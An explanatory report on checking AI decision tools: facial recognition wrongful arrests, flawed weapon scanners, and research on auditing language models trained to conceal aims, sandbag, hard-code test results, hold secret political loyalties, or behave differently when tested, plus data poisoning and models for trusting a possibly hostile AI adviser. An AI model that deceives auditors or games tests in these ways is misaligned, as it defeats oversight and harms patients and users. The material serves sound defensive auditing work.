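In January 2026, police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer, at his home in Southampton for a burglary in Milton Keynes, 100 miles away. A facial recognition search of a database had matched him to CCTV footage. According to Eastern Eye's *UK police wrongly arrest Asian man in Southampton after facial recognition error*, Choudhury has a beard, while the suspect had no facial hair and looked about ten years younger. Police held him for nearly ten hours. They had his photograph from an earlier mistaken arrest in 2021.

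Thames Valley Police apologised for the distress but denied that the arrest was unlawful or that racial profiling had influenced it. The force said officers had relied on their "own visual assessment" and that the software "did not determine the arrest", according to Attack of the Fanboy's *AI facial recognition technology wrongly targets innocent citizen*.

That defence wrongly treats the officers' look at the pictures as an independent check. Suppose one stranger in a million looks enough like the suspect to fool an officer. A database of 19 million people would hold about 19 of them, and the software is built to put them at the top of its list. If a fingerprint had led police to a man, his resemblance to the suspect would be strong extra evidence. After a face search, the resemblance adds much less because the software chose him for it. Phone records or proof of where he was at the time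 would be a better check.

Experiments suggest that a displayed match also changes how people judge the faces. In *Human-Algorithm Teaming in Face Recognition* (2020), Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin asked volunteers to rate how likely two pictures were to show the same person. Some pairs had a label saying that a computer or a person had already judged them to be the same or different. The labels shifted ratings by a full step on the scale, whichever source they named. The volunteers could still tell matching from non-matching pairs as well as before, but a "same" label made them more willing to call any pair a match.

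In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) gave people lists of similar faces produced by a passport system. Students made errors on more than half of the lists for adult faces, and passport officers who used the system at work did no better. Specialist facial examiners were 20 percentage points more accurate. An ordinary investigator's quick check of a match is therefore a weaker safeguard than a specialist's examination, even though both count as human review.

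We cannot conclude from Choudhury's case that bias in the algorithm caused his arrest, since false matches can happen to anyone. The inspectorate could not establish whether bias had contributed to any wrongful arrests. According to documents obtained by Wilding and Boffey, forces had reported none from database searches as of November 2025, but nobody knows how many people police have questioned after a false match. Live cameras have also led to mistakes. Officers in London detained Shaun Thompson, a campaigner against knife crime, while he proved his identity. He says they held him for 30 minutes, and he brought a legal case against the Metropolitan Police.

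In November 2026, US judge S. Chad Meredith held that the constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" (ID Tech, *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed*, 2026). He was refusing to dismiss a lawsuit by Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested and jailed in 2024 on suspicion of cheque fraud. Prosecutors dropped the charges after Osorio showed that he had not been at the bank. He alleges that the detective relied only on face recognition, although the department's own policy treats a match as no more than a lead. The court has not yet decided whether the detective did so.

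Two academic psychologists argue in The Conversation's *Facial recognition technology used by police is now very accurate* that public fears are out of date. They cite US government tests in which the best algorithms miss fewer than 1% of true matches with a false positive rate of 0.3%, and a UK police system that returns the correct identity in 99% of cases. But the 99% figure applies only when the right person is in the database. Someone like Choudhury is at risk when the right person is missing and the software returns whoever looks most similar.

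### Evolv's weapon scanners

Weapon detectors involve the same trade-off between missed threats and false alarms. Evolv Technologies sells walk-through scanners that are meant to pick out weapons while people keep their bags on. In November 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused the company of deceiving customers by claiming that its AI could detect weapons and ignore harmless personal items. The FTC said the scanners had missed weapons in schools and flagged laptops and other harmless items. More than 800 schools in 40 states used the scanners.

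In October 2022, a student carried a seven-inch knife through one of the scanners and stabbed another student. The school then raised the scanners' sensitivity, and the FTC put the resulting false alarm rate at 50%. If that means half of the pupils set off an alarm, staff at a school of 1,000 would have to check 500 bags every morning, with little time to look at each one properly.

Evolv settled without admitting wrongdoing. It agreed not to make unsupported claims about its scanners and to let some schools cancel their contracts. The company said the inquiry concerned past marketing language, not the value of its system to security staff. But marketing affects security too, because a school that expects few false alarms will assign too few people to check the alarms.

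### How a cancelled alert still brought armed police

In October 2025, armed police handcuffed and searched Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student, outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. He had been eating crisps after football practice. Omnilert software, which looks for guns in school camera images, had misidentified the empty packet as a weapon.

Several people handled the alert before police reached him. Omnilert's reviewers thought the picture seemed to show a gun and passed the alert to the school district's security staff, who saw no weapon and cancelled it. The principal had not seen the cancellation and reported the alert to the police officer assigned to the school, who called the local precinct for support. Officers arrived with their guns drawn.

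The software's alert was wrong, and Omnilert's reviewers failed to catch the error. The security staff caught it, but their correction never reached the principal, so the original alert went forward uncorrected.

Omnilert called the detection a false positive but said the process had worked as intended, because it had quickly brought the picture to human reviewers. The school superintendent also said the program had done what it was supposed to do. Baltimore County police said their officers had responded appropriately to the information they had at the time.

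Omnilert's defence covers only the steps up to the security staff's review. The district could have prevented what followed without better software, by sending every cancellation to everyone who had received the alert and by requiring the principal to check an alert's status with the security staff before calling the police. In a real emergency, this check would delay the call to the police, so the security staff would have to answer within seconds.

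## Models trained to conceal an aim

Obermeyer and colleagues compared the care-management score with patients' health and found a flaw, which nobody had designed the score to hide. A language model can be harder to check if someone has trained it to pursue an undisclosed aim, behave well under inspection and deny the aim when asked. Researchers call such an aim a hidden objective.

Researchers plant hidden aims or behaviours in their own models to test whether auditors notice them. Because the researchers know what they planted, they can score the auditors' answers. These experiments show what an audit can miss, but they don't measure how often a hospital or bank would buy such a model, because the models were built for the experiments and are not triage, hiring, credit or security tools in use.

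### Fifty-six models with something to hide

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) describes an early exercise of this kind. The researchers trained a model to conceal that it had learned to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its aim, and three identified it. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports that inspecting the model's internal representations could reveal its aim, but asking the model directly never worked under realistic conditions.

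One model and four teams are too few to give a success rate for each method, and a team cannot repeat the exercise once it knows the answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaced the human teams with an AI agent and tested it on 56 models, one for each combination of 14 behaviours, two ways of instilling them and two ways of training a model not to confess. All were copies of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The behaviours included flattering the user, promoting itself and subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Each was instilled with either example conversations that showed it or invented documents that described it. One of the two methods of training against confession explicitly penalised confessions.

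The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model at length and then submitted ten guesses about the model's behaviour. An audit succeeded if any guess was right. The agent investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools.

| What the agent could use | Access required | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | Chat window | 35.5% |
| Chat and a set of earlier test conversations | Chat window | 30.9% |
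| Chat and unusual prompts that the agent wrote itself | Control over the prompt's format | 34.5–35.0% |
| Chat and many unusual prompts from another model | Control over the prompt's format | 51.6–58.0% |
| Chat and "honesty steering" | The model's internals | 22.3% |

For the unusual prompts, the agent could write the opening words of the model's answer, ask the model to write the user's next message, or have it continue text outside the chat format. These prompts can work because a model that has learned to hide something when it answers as an assistant may still reveal it in another role.

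One model, for example, gave only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic and ordinary feedback to everyone else. Ordinary chat rarely exposed this. When the agent had the model write users' messages, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent then checked how the model treated them. Using this method, the agent identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. A hospital might use the same approach to check whether a tool favours one manufacturer's drugs.

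The five tools that gave access to the model's internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by about 3.5 points on models whose training had penalised confessions. Honesty steering, which pushes a model's activations towards those it has when answering honestly, did worst. It often made models report faults they did not have, and the agent followed these false leads.

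Tools that examine a model's internals helped in some cases. One model gave sceptical answers about AI regulation when discussing specific laws, and ordinary chat revealed this in only one of 16 runs. A tool that splits activations into recognisable features pointed to AI governance and criticism of government, and raised the number of successful runs to eight. Prompts from another model raised it to 15 without access to the first model's internals.

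An auditor also has to interpret what a tool finds. One model had learned to fake solutions to impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. The feature tool pointed to competitive programming, but the agent still asked generic questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues think such failures may become less common as agents improve, so the table may understate how much these tools could help a more capable auditor.

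The training method made at least as much difference as the choice of tool. The best tool, text continuation with prompts from another model, found the behaviour in about 85% of runs on models trained on documents. Its overall rate was 58.0%, which implies about 31% on models trained on example conversations. On models trained on conversations and also penalised for confessing, the average across all tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. It is unclear which of these models a model with a real concealed aim would most resemble. Such an aim could be harder to find than any of the behaviours tested, because the researchers instilled each one with narrow training, which can leave readable traces in a model's internals.

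Repeating the same audit helps less than one would expect from the average success rates. With ordinary chat, the agent identified a model that withheld information to protect animals in 60 of 64 runs, but a model that agreed with users' mistakes in only 17 of 64. Another round of chat would probably find the first behaviour again and often miss the second. With the earlier test conversations, the agent identified the first model in 37 runs and the second in 41. An auditor would do better to use both methods than to use either one twice.

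A buyer may have less access than the agent had. Some vendors offer only a chat window, and a buyer cannot question a tool that only returns a number. The buyer can still run paired-input tests on such a tool and compare its results with real outcomes.

### Harmless models that look suspicious

Every AuditBench model has a planted behaviour, so the benchmark cannot measure how often an auditor would accuse a harmless model. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) included harmless models in an exercise at the UK AI Security Institute, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. A model sandbags when it conceals its ability by underperforming in tests.

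One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged (deliberately underperformed). The team could also give the models odd but innocent habits, such as overusing double negatives. A second team had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbagging models without retraining any of them. It classified only one of the five correctly, missing one sandbagging model and wrongly flagging all three harmless ones. With another 80 person-hours and permission to retrain the models, it classified two correctly. This was no better than flagging every model, and worse than flagging none, which would have classified three correctly.

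Training on a single correct example of the test task restored full performance in the sandbagging models, but it sometimes improved the harmless ones too, so retraining was more useful as a repair than as a test. A hospital with a few reliable answers and permission to retrain its tool might therefore undo this type of underperformance without knowing whether it was there. Taylor and colleagues caution that their artificial sandbaggers may be easier to restore than a model that underperforms because of a goal it acquired in training. The exercise also involved few models and only one auditing team, so it cannot provide a reliable error rate.

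If concealed aims are rare, most flags may be false, as with alerts about rare security threats. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 tools have a concealed aim, and that an audit flags 58% of those tools and 10% of the others (the 10% is an assumption). The audit then flags 58 tools correctly and 990 wrongly, so only about 6% of its flags are right. If a tool passes, the chance that it has a concealed aim falls from 1% to about 0.5%. Neither a flag nor a pass would therefore establish whether a particular tool has a concealed aim.

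### When a model can tell that it is being tested

Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and behave differently in the two, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. If a model detects that it is being tested, the results may not show a hospital how it will behave with patients.

A hypothetical version of the Westfield hospital's tool ranks costly patients too low unless a case looks like a test. The hospital tests it on 100 cases about costly patients. The tool recognises 95 of them as tests and ranks them correctly. The hospital sees five errors and may attribute them to chance, although in real use the tool would rank nearly every costly patient too low. Writing more cases in the same style would only measure the misleading 5% error rate more precisely.

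Real patient records would probably make a better test, because their abbreviations and irrelevant notes make them look less like they were written for an audit. The hospital can also compare the tool's rankings before and after deployment. If the patients are similar but those who are costly to treat drop down the list, the hospital has a reason to investigate.

Bengio and colleagues also warn that failing to find risks does not show that the risks are low, because testers often miss faults, especially when they have limited access or resources.

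Auditors can also check the reasoning that many models write before they answer, where a reader or another model may spot a plan to underperform. But written reasoning can omit what drove a decision, as it did when hiring models gave neutral explanations for biased choices. Taylor and colleagues trained their sandbaggers to underperform directly, so the models had no need to plan in writing and this check could not catch them. A model that did reason about its strategy might be easier to detect, though it might also adapt to resist the auditors.

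### Harm confined to rare cases

A harmful pattern can pass an ordinary test even if the model cannot recognise the test, because the cases that trigger it may not be included. If the pattern affects a share q of cases, the chance that a random sample of n cases contains none of them is:

(1 − q)ⁿ

If one case in 10,000 triggers the concealed behavior, a sample of 1,000 cases has a 90% chance of containing none. A hospital would need to test about 30,000 cases for a 95% chance of including at least one. Even then, a single wrong answer among 30,000 would look like an ordinary error.

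Lamerton and Roger built models with a secret loyalty to one politician. The models encouraged users to take extreme, harmful actions that favoured the politician, but only if the user already held certain extreme views. They did this about 70% of the time in new conversations that met this condition, compared with at most 2.5% of the time in similar conversations that did not.

Questioning the models did not reveal a secret loyalty when auditors knew only that a model might have one, or when they knew which circumstances would trigger it but not whom it favoured. Once they knew which politician the model favoured, 10% to 17% of the answers to direct questions revealed the loyalty, or three to five answers in 30 attempts. Lamerton and Roger fairly describe detection as low overall, but an attentive auditor who suspected the right politician would probably notice at that rate. When the planted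 examples made up a smaller share of the training data, direct questions produced at most one revealing answer in 30.

Without a suspect, the search quickly becomes too large. Checking 100 possible beneficiaries in 50 possible circumstances, with 20 conversations for each combination, would take 100,000 conversations. A hospital or lender might narrow the list to those with an obvious commercial interest, such as the vendor, its parent company, an insurer or a drug manufacturer, but this would miss an outsider who had tampered with the model.

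Searching the training data was more promising because it did not require a suspect. Lamerton and Roger asked another language model to rate how concerning 100 randomly chosen training conversations were. When one conversation in eight was planted, seven received the highest rating, and five of those were planted. When one in 32 was planted, three received the highest rating, and one of those was planted. A sample of 100 would contain on average about 12 planted conversations in the first case and three in the second, so the highest rating probably missed more than half of them, though one disturbing example may be enough to start an investigation.

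The numbers are too small to show how reliable the search is. If one in 10,000 examples were planted, a sample of 100 would almost certainly contain none, and the auditor would have to read far more of the data. An attacker might also write examples that look innocent. A hospital that licenses a model will seldom have the training data, so the developer, or an auditor with the developer's cooperation, would have to do the search.

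### False medical text in the training data

The developer may not know about the tampering, because outsiders can influence some of the text in a model's training data. Putting false or malicious material there to change the model's behaviour is called data poisoning.

The review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes a 2025 *Nature Medicine* study in which Alber and colleagues made medical misinformation 0.001% of a model's training data. Harmful answers to prompts designed to elicit them increased by 4.8%, while scores on standard language benchmarks did not change. The model had not been trained to conceal anything, but the benchmarks did not reveal the false information it had learned because they did not test for it.

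A safeguard checked the model's answers against a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of relationships between diseases, drugs and the like. It caught 91.9% of the harmful answers. Its F1 score, which combines this figure with the share of flags that were correct, was 85.7%, which implies that about four in five flags were correct.

Unlike a test before purchase, this check can examine every answer the model gives in use, whether or not the model can tell when it is being tested. It works best when an answer contains a factual claim, for example that a drug is safe in pregnancy. A database of medical facts would be little help in checking a tool that only placed one patient below another in a queue.

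A larger training set does not necessarily weaken the effect of malicious documents. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) tested models trained on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process. About 250 malicious documents compromised models of every size to a similar degree. If each document contained 1,000 tokens, the malicious share would be about 0.004% of the smallest training set and 0.0001% of the largest. A developer who set a limit on the share of suspicious text could therefore miss an effective attack on a large model.

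Someone with access to a finished model can also tamper with it directly. In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, a 2024 study, researchers inserted false biomedical facts into a model by changing 1.1% of its weights, the numbers that determine its output. They tested the method on 1,025 such facts, and the model performed about as well as before on other biomedical tasks. Searching the training data would not reveal the tampering, because the data contains nothing wrong. A hospital would need to control who can alter the model and confirm that its copy matches the developer's.

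*Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, a 2026 review of risks in health systems, notes that standard tests cannot distinguish such compromised models from clean ones. It also says that having experts screen all the training data would be impractical and too expensive. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* advises health systems not to use benchmark scores as their main evidence of safety.

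According to the same guidance, risks at the point of use are often more pressing than poisoned training data for tools that retrieve documents or act on a user's behalf. A web page or clinical note can contain instructions that change the model's behaviour when it processes them. A hospital that spent its whole security budget on training data could miss this simpler attack, which leaves the model unchanged.

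### Bad advice that spreads to other subjects

Training a model on harmful examples in one field can also make it behave badly in others, which researchers call emergent misalignment. For example, a model trained on incorrect medical advice may answer unrelated questions by recommending self-harm or expressing a desire to take over the world. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) summarises evidence that harmless versions of the same training data do not cause comparable misbehaviour, so additional training alone does not explain the effect.

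*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) tested how general the effect was. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o to generate 6,000 user questions in each of several fields, including health, law and personal finance. They then generated correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Training on wrong answers caused significant misalignment in every field, and subtly wrong answers caused slightly more than obviously wrong ones. This matters in practice because people reviewing training data are less likely to notice subtle errors.

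Good behaviour before harmful training gave models little protection against misalignment. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), researchers trained four models on three sets of harmful examples: bad medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement of extreme sports. All four became broadly misaligned after each set, including models that had misbehaved much less than others beforehand.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that in most cases, stopping training early prevented the wider misalignment while the model kept more than 90% of its performance on the training task. With medical advice, however, the misalignment appeared early, and the researchers could not separate it from learning the task. They suggest that reckless advice to patients is closer than insecure computer code to what the misalignment questions test. They also found that only five of 15 affected models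 showed both misalignment and a loss of truthfulness, so a developer who measured only one could miss the other.

Misalignment does not always spread, however. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes six models trained on the same three types of harmful advice, but with ordinary conversations as half of the training data. Only one, trained on risky financial advice, showed significant misalignment on unrelated questions (18%). The spread was negligible in both models trained on bad medical advice.

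Misalignment that spreads beyond medicine can help an auditor, because strange answers about unrelated subjects may be the first sign that something was wrong with a model's medical training. Mixing ordinary conversations into the training data could remove that sign without correcting the medical advice. A hospital therefore still has to check what a model tells patients about their medicines, even if it answers questions about ethics sensibly.

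## How much to rely on an adviser that may be misaligned

Even if an audit leaves a hospital unsure whether its AI tool has a concealed aim, the hospital must decide how much to use it. In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2025) take this uncertainty as given. They use economic theory to ask what information a hospital should give an AI that may be either a perfect ally or a perfect enemy.

### A false report that matches the known total

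In the model, the hospital gains 1 for each patient it treats who needs the treatment, loses 1 for each it treats who doesn't, and gets 0 for each it leaves untreated. Past data show what share of patients need the treatment. The hospital gives the AI a new attribute of the patients, such as a pattern in their heartbeat recordings, without knowing how it relates to need. The AI reports what share of patients with the attribute need treatment, and what share of those without it do. The hospital then treats everyone in any group where the reported share is at least half.

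The hospital checks that the reported shares add up to the total it already knows. An aligned AI reports the true shares, while a misaligned AI has the same information but gives the most damaging report that will pass the check.

Suppose 40 of 100 patients need treatment, and the attribute splits the patients into groups of 40 and 60. In fact, the smaller group contains exactly the patients who need treatment.

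| | Need treatment in the group of 40 | Need treatment in the group of 60 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest report | 40 (100%) | 0 | 40 |
| False report | 0 | 40 (67%) | 40 |

After the honest report, the hospital treats the right 40 patients and gains an average of 0.4 per patient across all 100. After the false one, it treats the 60 patients who don't need treatment and loses an average of 0.6. Without the AI, it would treat nobody and get 0, since treating everyone would bring 40 gains and 60 losses.

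Both reports pass because the check covers only the total. The false report has the same fault as a risk score that is calibrated overall but wrong within each group.

If the hospital puts a weight of q on the best case and 1 − q on the worst, full reliance on the AI beats doing without it when:

0.4q − 0.6(1 − q) > 0, so q > 0.6

One can read q as the probability that the AI is aligned, though the two cases also differ in how the attribute relates to need.

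### Trust, distrust and hedging

The hospital's third option is to give the AI an attribute that isolates just under 20 of the 100 patients. An honest AI can then identify up to 20 patients who need treatment, and a hostile one can get up to 20 treated who don't. The hostile AI cannot get the other patients, who number just over 80, treated, because it would have to report that at least half of them need treatment, which would exceed the known total of 40.

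Fudenberg and Liang call this the hedge point. They call full reliance the trust point and no reliance the distrust point. In the example, hedging yields a gain once q exceeds 0.5, but full trust is best only when q exceeds two thirds. At q = 0.6, hedging gains 0.04 per patient, while full trust only breaks even.

The same reasoning gives a general limit. If a share p of patients need treatment, a false report can get at most 2p of them treated, since at least half of those patients must appear to need it. The results for different values of p look like this:

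| Share needing treatment | Hedge: worst and best case | Full trust: worst and best case | Full trust is best when q exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | not needed | −0.30 and 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 34% | −0.32 and 0.32 | −0.66 and 0.34 | 0.94 |
| 40% | −0.20 and 0.20 | −0.60 and 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 48% | −0.04 and 0.04 | −0.52 and 0.48 | 0.52 |

Under full trust, the worst case jumps when the share of patients who need treatment passes one third. Below that level, a hostile AI can misuse only the small group that the attribute isolates, but above it the AI can have the larger group treated instead, reaching every patient who doesn't need treatment.

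The closer need is to 50%, the more patients a false report can cover, and the less the hospital can safely reveal. At 48%, the hedge isolates only 4% of patients, so it gains the hospital little. As a hospital grows more suspicious of the AI, it should therefore start hedging in the 34% group while it still trusts the AI in the 48% group, because good advice helps most where the hospital's own data put need closest to 50%. Once q falls below 0.5, it should stop consulting the AI in every group.

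When more than half of the patients need treatment, the hospital's default is to treat everyone, and the danger is that the AI will advise against treating patients who need it. If 70 of 100 patients need treatment, the default gains 40. An honest AI can raise the gain to 70 by identifying the 30 who don't need treatment. A hostile AI can cut it to 10 by persuading the hospital not to treat 30 patients who need treatment.

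### Capping the harm

Attributes that pick out rare groups limit how much damage a misaligned AI can do. Suppose 30% of patients need treatment and the hospital will accept wrongly treating at most 10%. The hospital can give the AI an attribute that picks out 10% of patients, or several that pick out rarer groups adding up to 10%. The AI cannot get the other 90% treated, because it would have to claim that at least 45% of all patients need treatment when only 30% do.

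The ceiling also limits the benefit, since an honest AI can now help at most 10% of patients. The break-even value of q is still 0.5. Rare groups therefore suit a hospital with a firm limit on how much harm it will risk, but they don't make the gamble more favourable.

A revised version of *Friend or Foe* by Fudenberg and Liang (2026) adds a simpler control, in which the hospital decides how many patients in each group to treat and the AI only chooses which ones. In the first example, a hostile AI told to pick 40 patients will at worst pick 40 who don't need treatment, so the worst case improves from −0.6 to −0.4. The break-even value of q falls to 0.5, and the hospital no longer needs to hedge. Fudenberg and Liang show that this design is never worse than asking the AI for a report.

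A care-management programme with a fixed number of places already works this way. The fixed number didn't stop the cost-based score from passing over sick Black patients, because it limits how many people the score selects but doesn't affect which ones.

To make the gamble itself more favourable, the hospital has to limit what the AI's information can reveal. In one of the revised paper's examples, scaled up here to 180 patients, 80 need treatment and the hospital puts a weight of only 3/8 on the best case. With unrestricted information it should ignore the AI. Suppose instead that it can find an attribute that never marks out patients with less than a one-in-three chance of needing treatment, and that it tells the AI to pick 30 patients. At best, all 30 need treatment, a gain of 30. At worst, 10 of them do and 20 don't, a loss of 10. The weighted result is:

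3/8 × 30 − 5/8 × 10 = 5

Consulting the AI is now worthwhile, even though the hospital thinks the worst case is more likely. The restriction deliberately lets the attribute single out patients who certainly need treatment, but not patients who certainly don't, because a hostile AI would pick those patients. In a group where most patients need treatment, the hospital should reverse the restriction.

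This protection is weakest where few patients need treatment. In a group where 10% need it, no attribute can guarantee that every patient who has it is more than 10% likely to need treatment, so at least 90% of a hostile AI's choices could be wrong. The revised paper compares three age groups in which 44%, 70% and 10% of patients need treatment. A hospital that grows more cautious should stop relying on the AI in the 10% group first and in the 44% group last.

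But a hospital would probably struggle to know such a limit in advance. Records good enough to show that at least a third of patients need treatment at every value of an attribute might also be good enough to check the AI's claims about that attribute directly. Fudenberg and Liang acknowledge that they treat these limits as free choices, and they suggest deriving them from the data as future work.

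### An all-knowing enemy

Few misaligned tools would behave like the enemy in this model, which can identify exactly who needs treatment and aims to do as much harm as possible. The hypothetical Westfield tool, for example, harmed patients as a by-product of saving money. Suppose an AI in the 40/60 example is biased towards more treatment, perhaps because its vendor also sells the drug, and the attribute is unrelated to need. The AI would give the same false report, and the hospital would treat the group of 60. But 24 of those patients would need treatment and 36 would not, so the loss would be 0.12 per patient instead of 0.6.

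The worst case also assumes bad luck. It combines a hostile AI with the most harmful possible relationship between the attribute and need, while the best case combines an honest AI with the most helpful one. In an appendix to the 2025 version, Fudenberg and Liang separate the two for groups where less than a third need treatment. With 30 of 100 patients needing treatment and an attribute that isolates 30, the hospital's total gains are:

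| | Most favourable relationship | Least favourable relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned AI | 30 | 0 |
| Hostile AI | 0 | −30 |

An honest AI with a useless attribute reports that it is useless. A hostile AI whose attribute identifies exactly the patients who need treatment can do no worse than conceal this, because it cannot get anyone else treated. If r is the weight on the least favourable relationship, the expected gain is 30 × (q − r), so consulting the AI is worthwhile whenever q is greater than r. A hospital that expects its attributes to be informative can therefore accept more doubt about the AI than the simple threshold of 0.5 allows.

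Other assumptions make the model too optimistic. One is that an unneeded treatment does only as much harm as a needed one does good. If it did ten times as much harm, the hospital would treat only groups with a reported need of at least 10/11. The original lie would fail, but a hostile AI could still get 40 patients treated unnecessarily, for a loss of 400 against a possible gain of 40. The hospital would then need a q of about 0.91 to rely on the AI fully.

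The model also lets the hospital choose attributes that divide patients in any proportion. A language model that reads a patient's full notes sees hundreds of details, and each one gives a hostile AI more ways to group patients. Suppose 30 of 100 patients need treatment. With one well-chosen attribute, the worst case is −0.3. With full notes, the AI could pick out 60 patients who don't need treatment and report that half of them do. That matches the known total of 30, and the worst case doubles to −0.6. The best case is still 0.3, so the full notes add risk without any benefit. In practice, full notes would often help an honest AI too, because hospitals seldom have one attribute that identifies everyone who needs treatment.

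Perhaps the biggest simplification is that the hospital decides once and never learns from the results. A real hospital could first treat ten patients from the group of 60. If two thirds of the group needed treatment, the chance that none of the ten did would be about one in 59,000, so a small trial would expose the lie. This works only if the hospital can tell afterwards who needed treatment, which it often can't, and a hostile AI might give good advice until the trial was over.

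### Partly misaligned advisers

Fudenberg and Liang leave partial misalignment to future work, and other theorists have begun to study it. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) finds that delegating every type of problem to an AI requires its values to match the user's almost perfectly. Delegating one type of problem can be sensible even with moderate misalignment, if the AI is sufficiently more accurate than the user or can do things the user can't. By this reasoning, a hospital might use a tool with a slight commercial bias to read scans but not to choose between suppliers.

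*Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) estimates how much an adviser with its own agenda can help. A person guesses the answers to a set of yes/no questions, and the AI, which knows the answers, chooses what to reveal so that the person says "yes" as often as possible. The person's expected number of right answers can be at most one and a half times the number without the AI, so someone who would average 60 out of 100 alone could average at most 90 with it. Nobody knows whether the true limit is that high, since the most favourable case in the paper gives a gain of about 26%. This AI is much less dangerous than the one in *Friend or Foe*, because the person knows how it chooses what to reveal and can allow for that.

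Even an aligned AI can make decisions worse. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) models a user who can pay for more information after seeing the AI's advice. The advice may make a doctor sure enough to skip a scan she would otherwise have ordered, even though the scan might have been more informative than the advice. She saves the cost of the scan, but her decision is worse on average. *Friend or Foe* doesn't capture this effect because it treats what the hospital knows without the AI as fixed.

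A hospital could also consult several AIs. Fudenberg and Liang cite a 2025 result by Collina and colleagues that consulting competing AIs with different misaligned aims can work about as well as consulting one aligned AI.

### Tests that look like real work

Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, take the opposite approach and try to make a misaligned AI reveal itself. The user runs several tests and puts the AI to work only if it acts well in all of them. A misaligned AI that can recognise a test will act well until the tests are over, so the user learns nothing from them. To prevent this, the user makes the tests look exactly like the real task and runs each on a fresh copy of the AI with no memory of the other tests.

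The misaligned AI in this model gains R if it acts badly in real use, loses 1 if it acts well there, and gets 0 if the user rejects it. It cannot tell which situation it is in, so it has to act well with the same probability, x, every time. If it always acts badly, it fails the tests. If it always acts well, it passes but never gets what it wants. With N tests, its expected payoff is:

xᴺ × [R(1 − x) − x]

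This is highest when x = N/(N + 1) × R/(R + 1). If R is 9, the AI acts well 45% of the time when there is one test and 88% of the time when there are 50. With more tests, the AI acts well more often, but it also has more chances to act badly, and the second effect is always larger.

| Tests | Misaligned AI passes them all | Honest AI with a 5% error rate passes them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 95% |
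| 10 | 13% | 60% |
| 50 | 0.2% | 8% |

The last column is not part of the theory. Chen and colleagues assume that an aligned AI never makes a mistake, so a single bad action proves misalignment. Real tools make random errors, so a hospital that required 50 perfect answers would reject nearly every aligned tool along with the misaligned ones.

A lower pass mark would let honest tools through, and the theory suggests that it need not be disastrous. With a pass mark of 85% and a very large number of tests, a misaligned AI with R = 9 would act well slightly more than 85% of the time, both in tests and in real use, because it cannot tell them apart. If good and bad actions matter equally, such an AI is still worth about 0.7 per task to the user. But the user must be able to commit to rejecting any AI that falls below the mark, even one worth using, because an AI that expects the user to accept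 it anyway has no reason to act well. Without that commitment, the user can do no better than use aligned AIs and reject the rest.

Chen and colleagues also consider an AI that remembers its tests but doesn't know how many there will be. In theory, a random number of tests can work just as well if the user commits to the number drawn, but without that commitment the tests are worthless. The commitment is also harder to keep, because the user may have to put an AI to work at a point where a misaligned one would certainly act badly.

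Unannounced tests and restricted information could be combined. If a hospital initially gives an AI a 50% chance of being aligned, and the AI passes ten tests that an aligned AI would certainly pass, that probability rises to about 88%. In the 40/60 example, this is enough to justify full trust. The calculation is only a rough guide, because the two models define misalignment differently.

Models can increasingly recognise tests, which threatens the central assumption, but that assumption does not have to hold perfectly. Chen and colleagues prove that tests still expose misaligned AIs in the long run if every clue the AI might see in real use also appears in some of the tests. The Westfield tool recognised 95 of 100 cases as tests, so at that rate the hospital would need about 200 cases to get ten that look real to it. But if some clue appears only in real use, such as a live feed of free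 beds, the AI can wait for that clue before misbehaving, and no number of tests will expose it.

The approach also requires tasks that the hospital can imitate convincingly, grade reliably, and test without real consequences. Ranking patients from old records comes fairly close to meeting these requirements. Managing someone's treatment over several months is much harder to imitate or grade, and Chen and colleagues suspect that the most valuable uses of AI will often be like this.

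## Safeguards across sectors and the errors they catch

Hospitals, employers, lenders and police forces can check a tool in ways other than testing it on old records. The table compares six of these by the kind of error they can reveal. Its entries are judgments based on how each safeguard works, not measured detection rates.

| Safeguard | Noise | Group bias | Wrong target | Concealed aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
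| Silent trial | Yes | Yes, if each group has enough cases | Only if someone compares the scores with a second outcome | Only if the trial includes the cases it affects |
| Monitoring outcomes by group | Partly | Yes, for groups in the records | Only with a second outcome | Only if the harm falls on a recorded group |
| Random expert review | Yes, if errors are common | Weak for small groups | Yes, if reviewers judge what the user cares about | Very weak if the harm is rare |
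| Withholding or referring uncertain cases | Yes, if the tool's uncertainty is accurate | Little | No | No |
| Second model | Partly | Only if it lacks the same bias | Only if it has a different target | Possibly, if it has a different origin |
| Appeal | Single errors that a person can prove | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely |

### Silent trials

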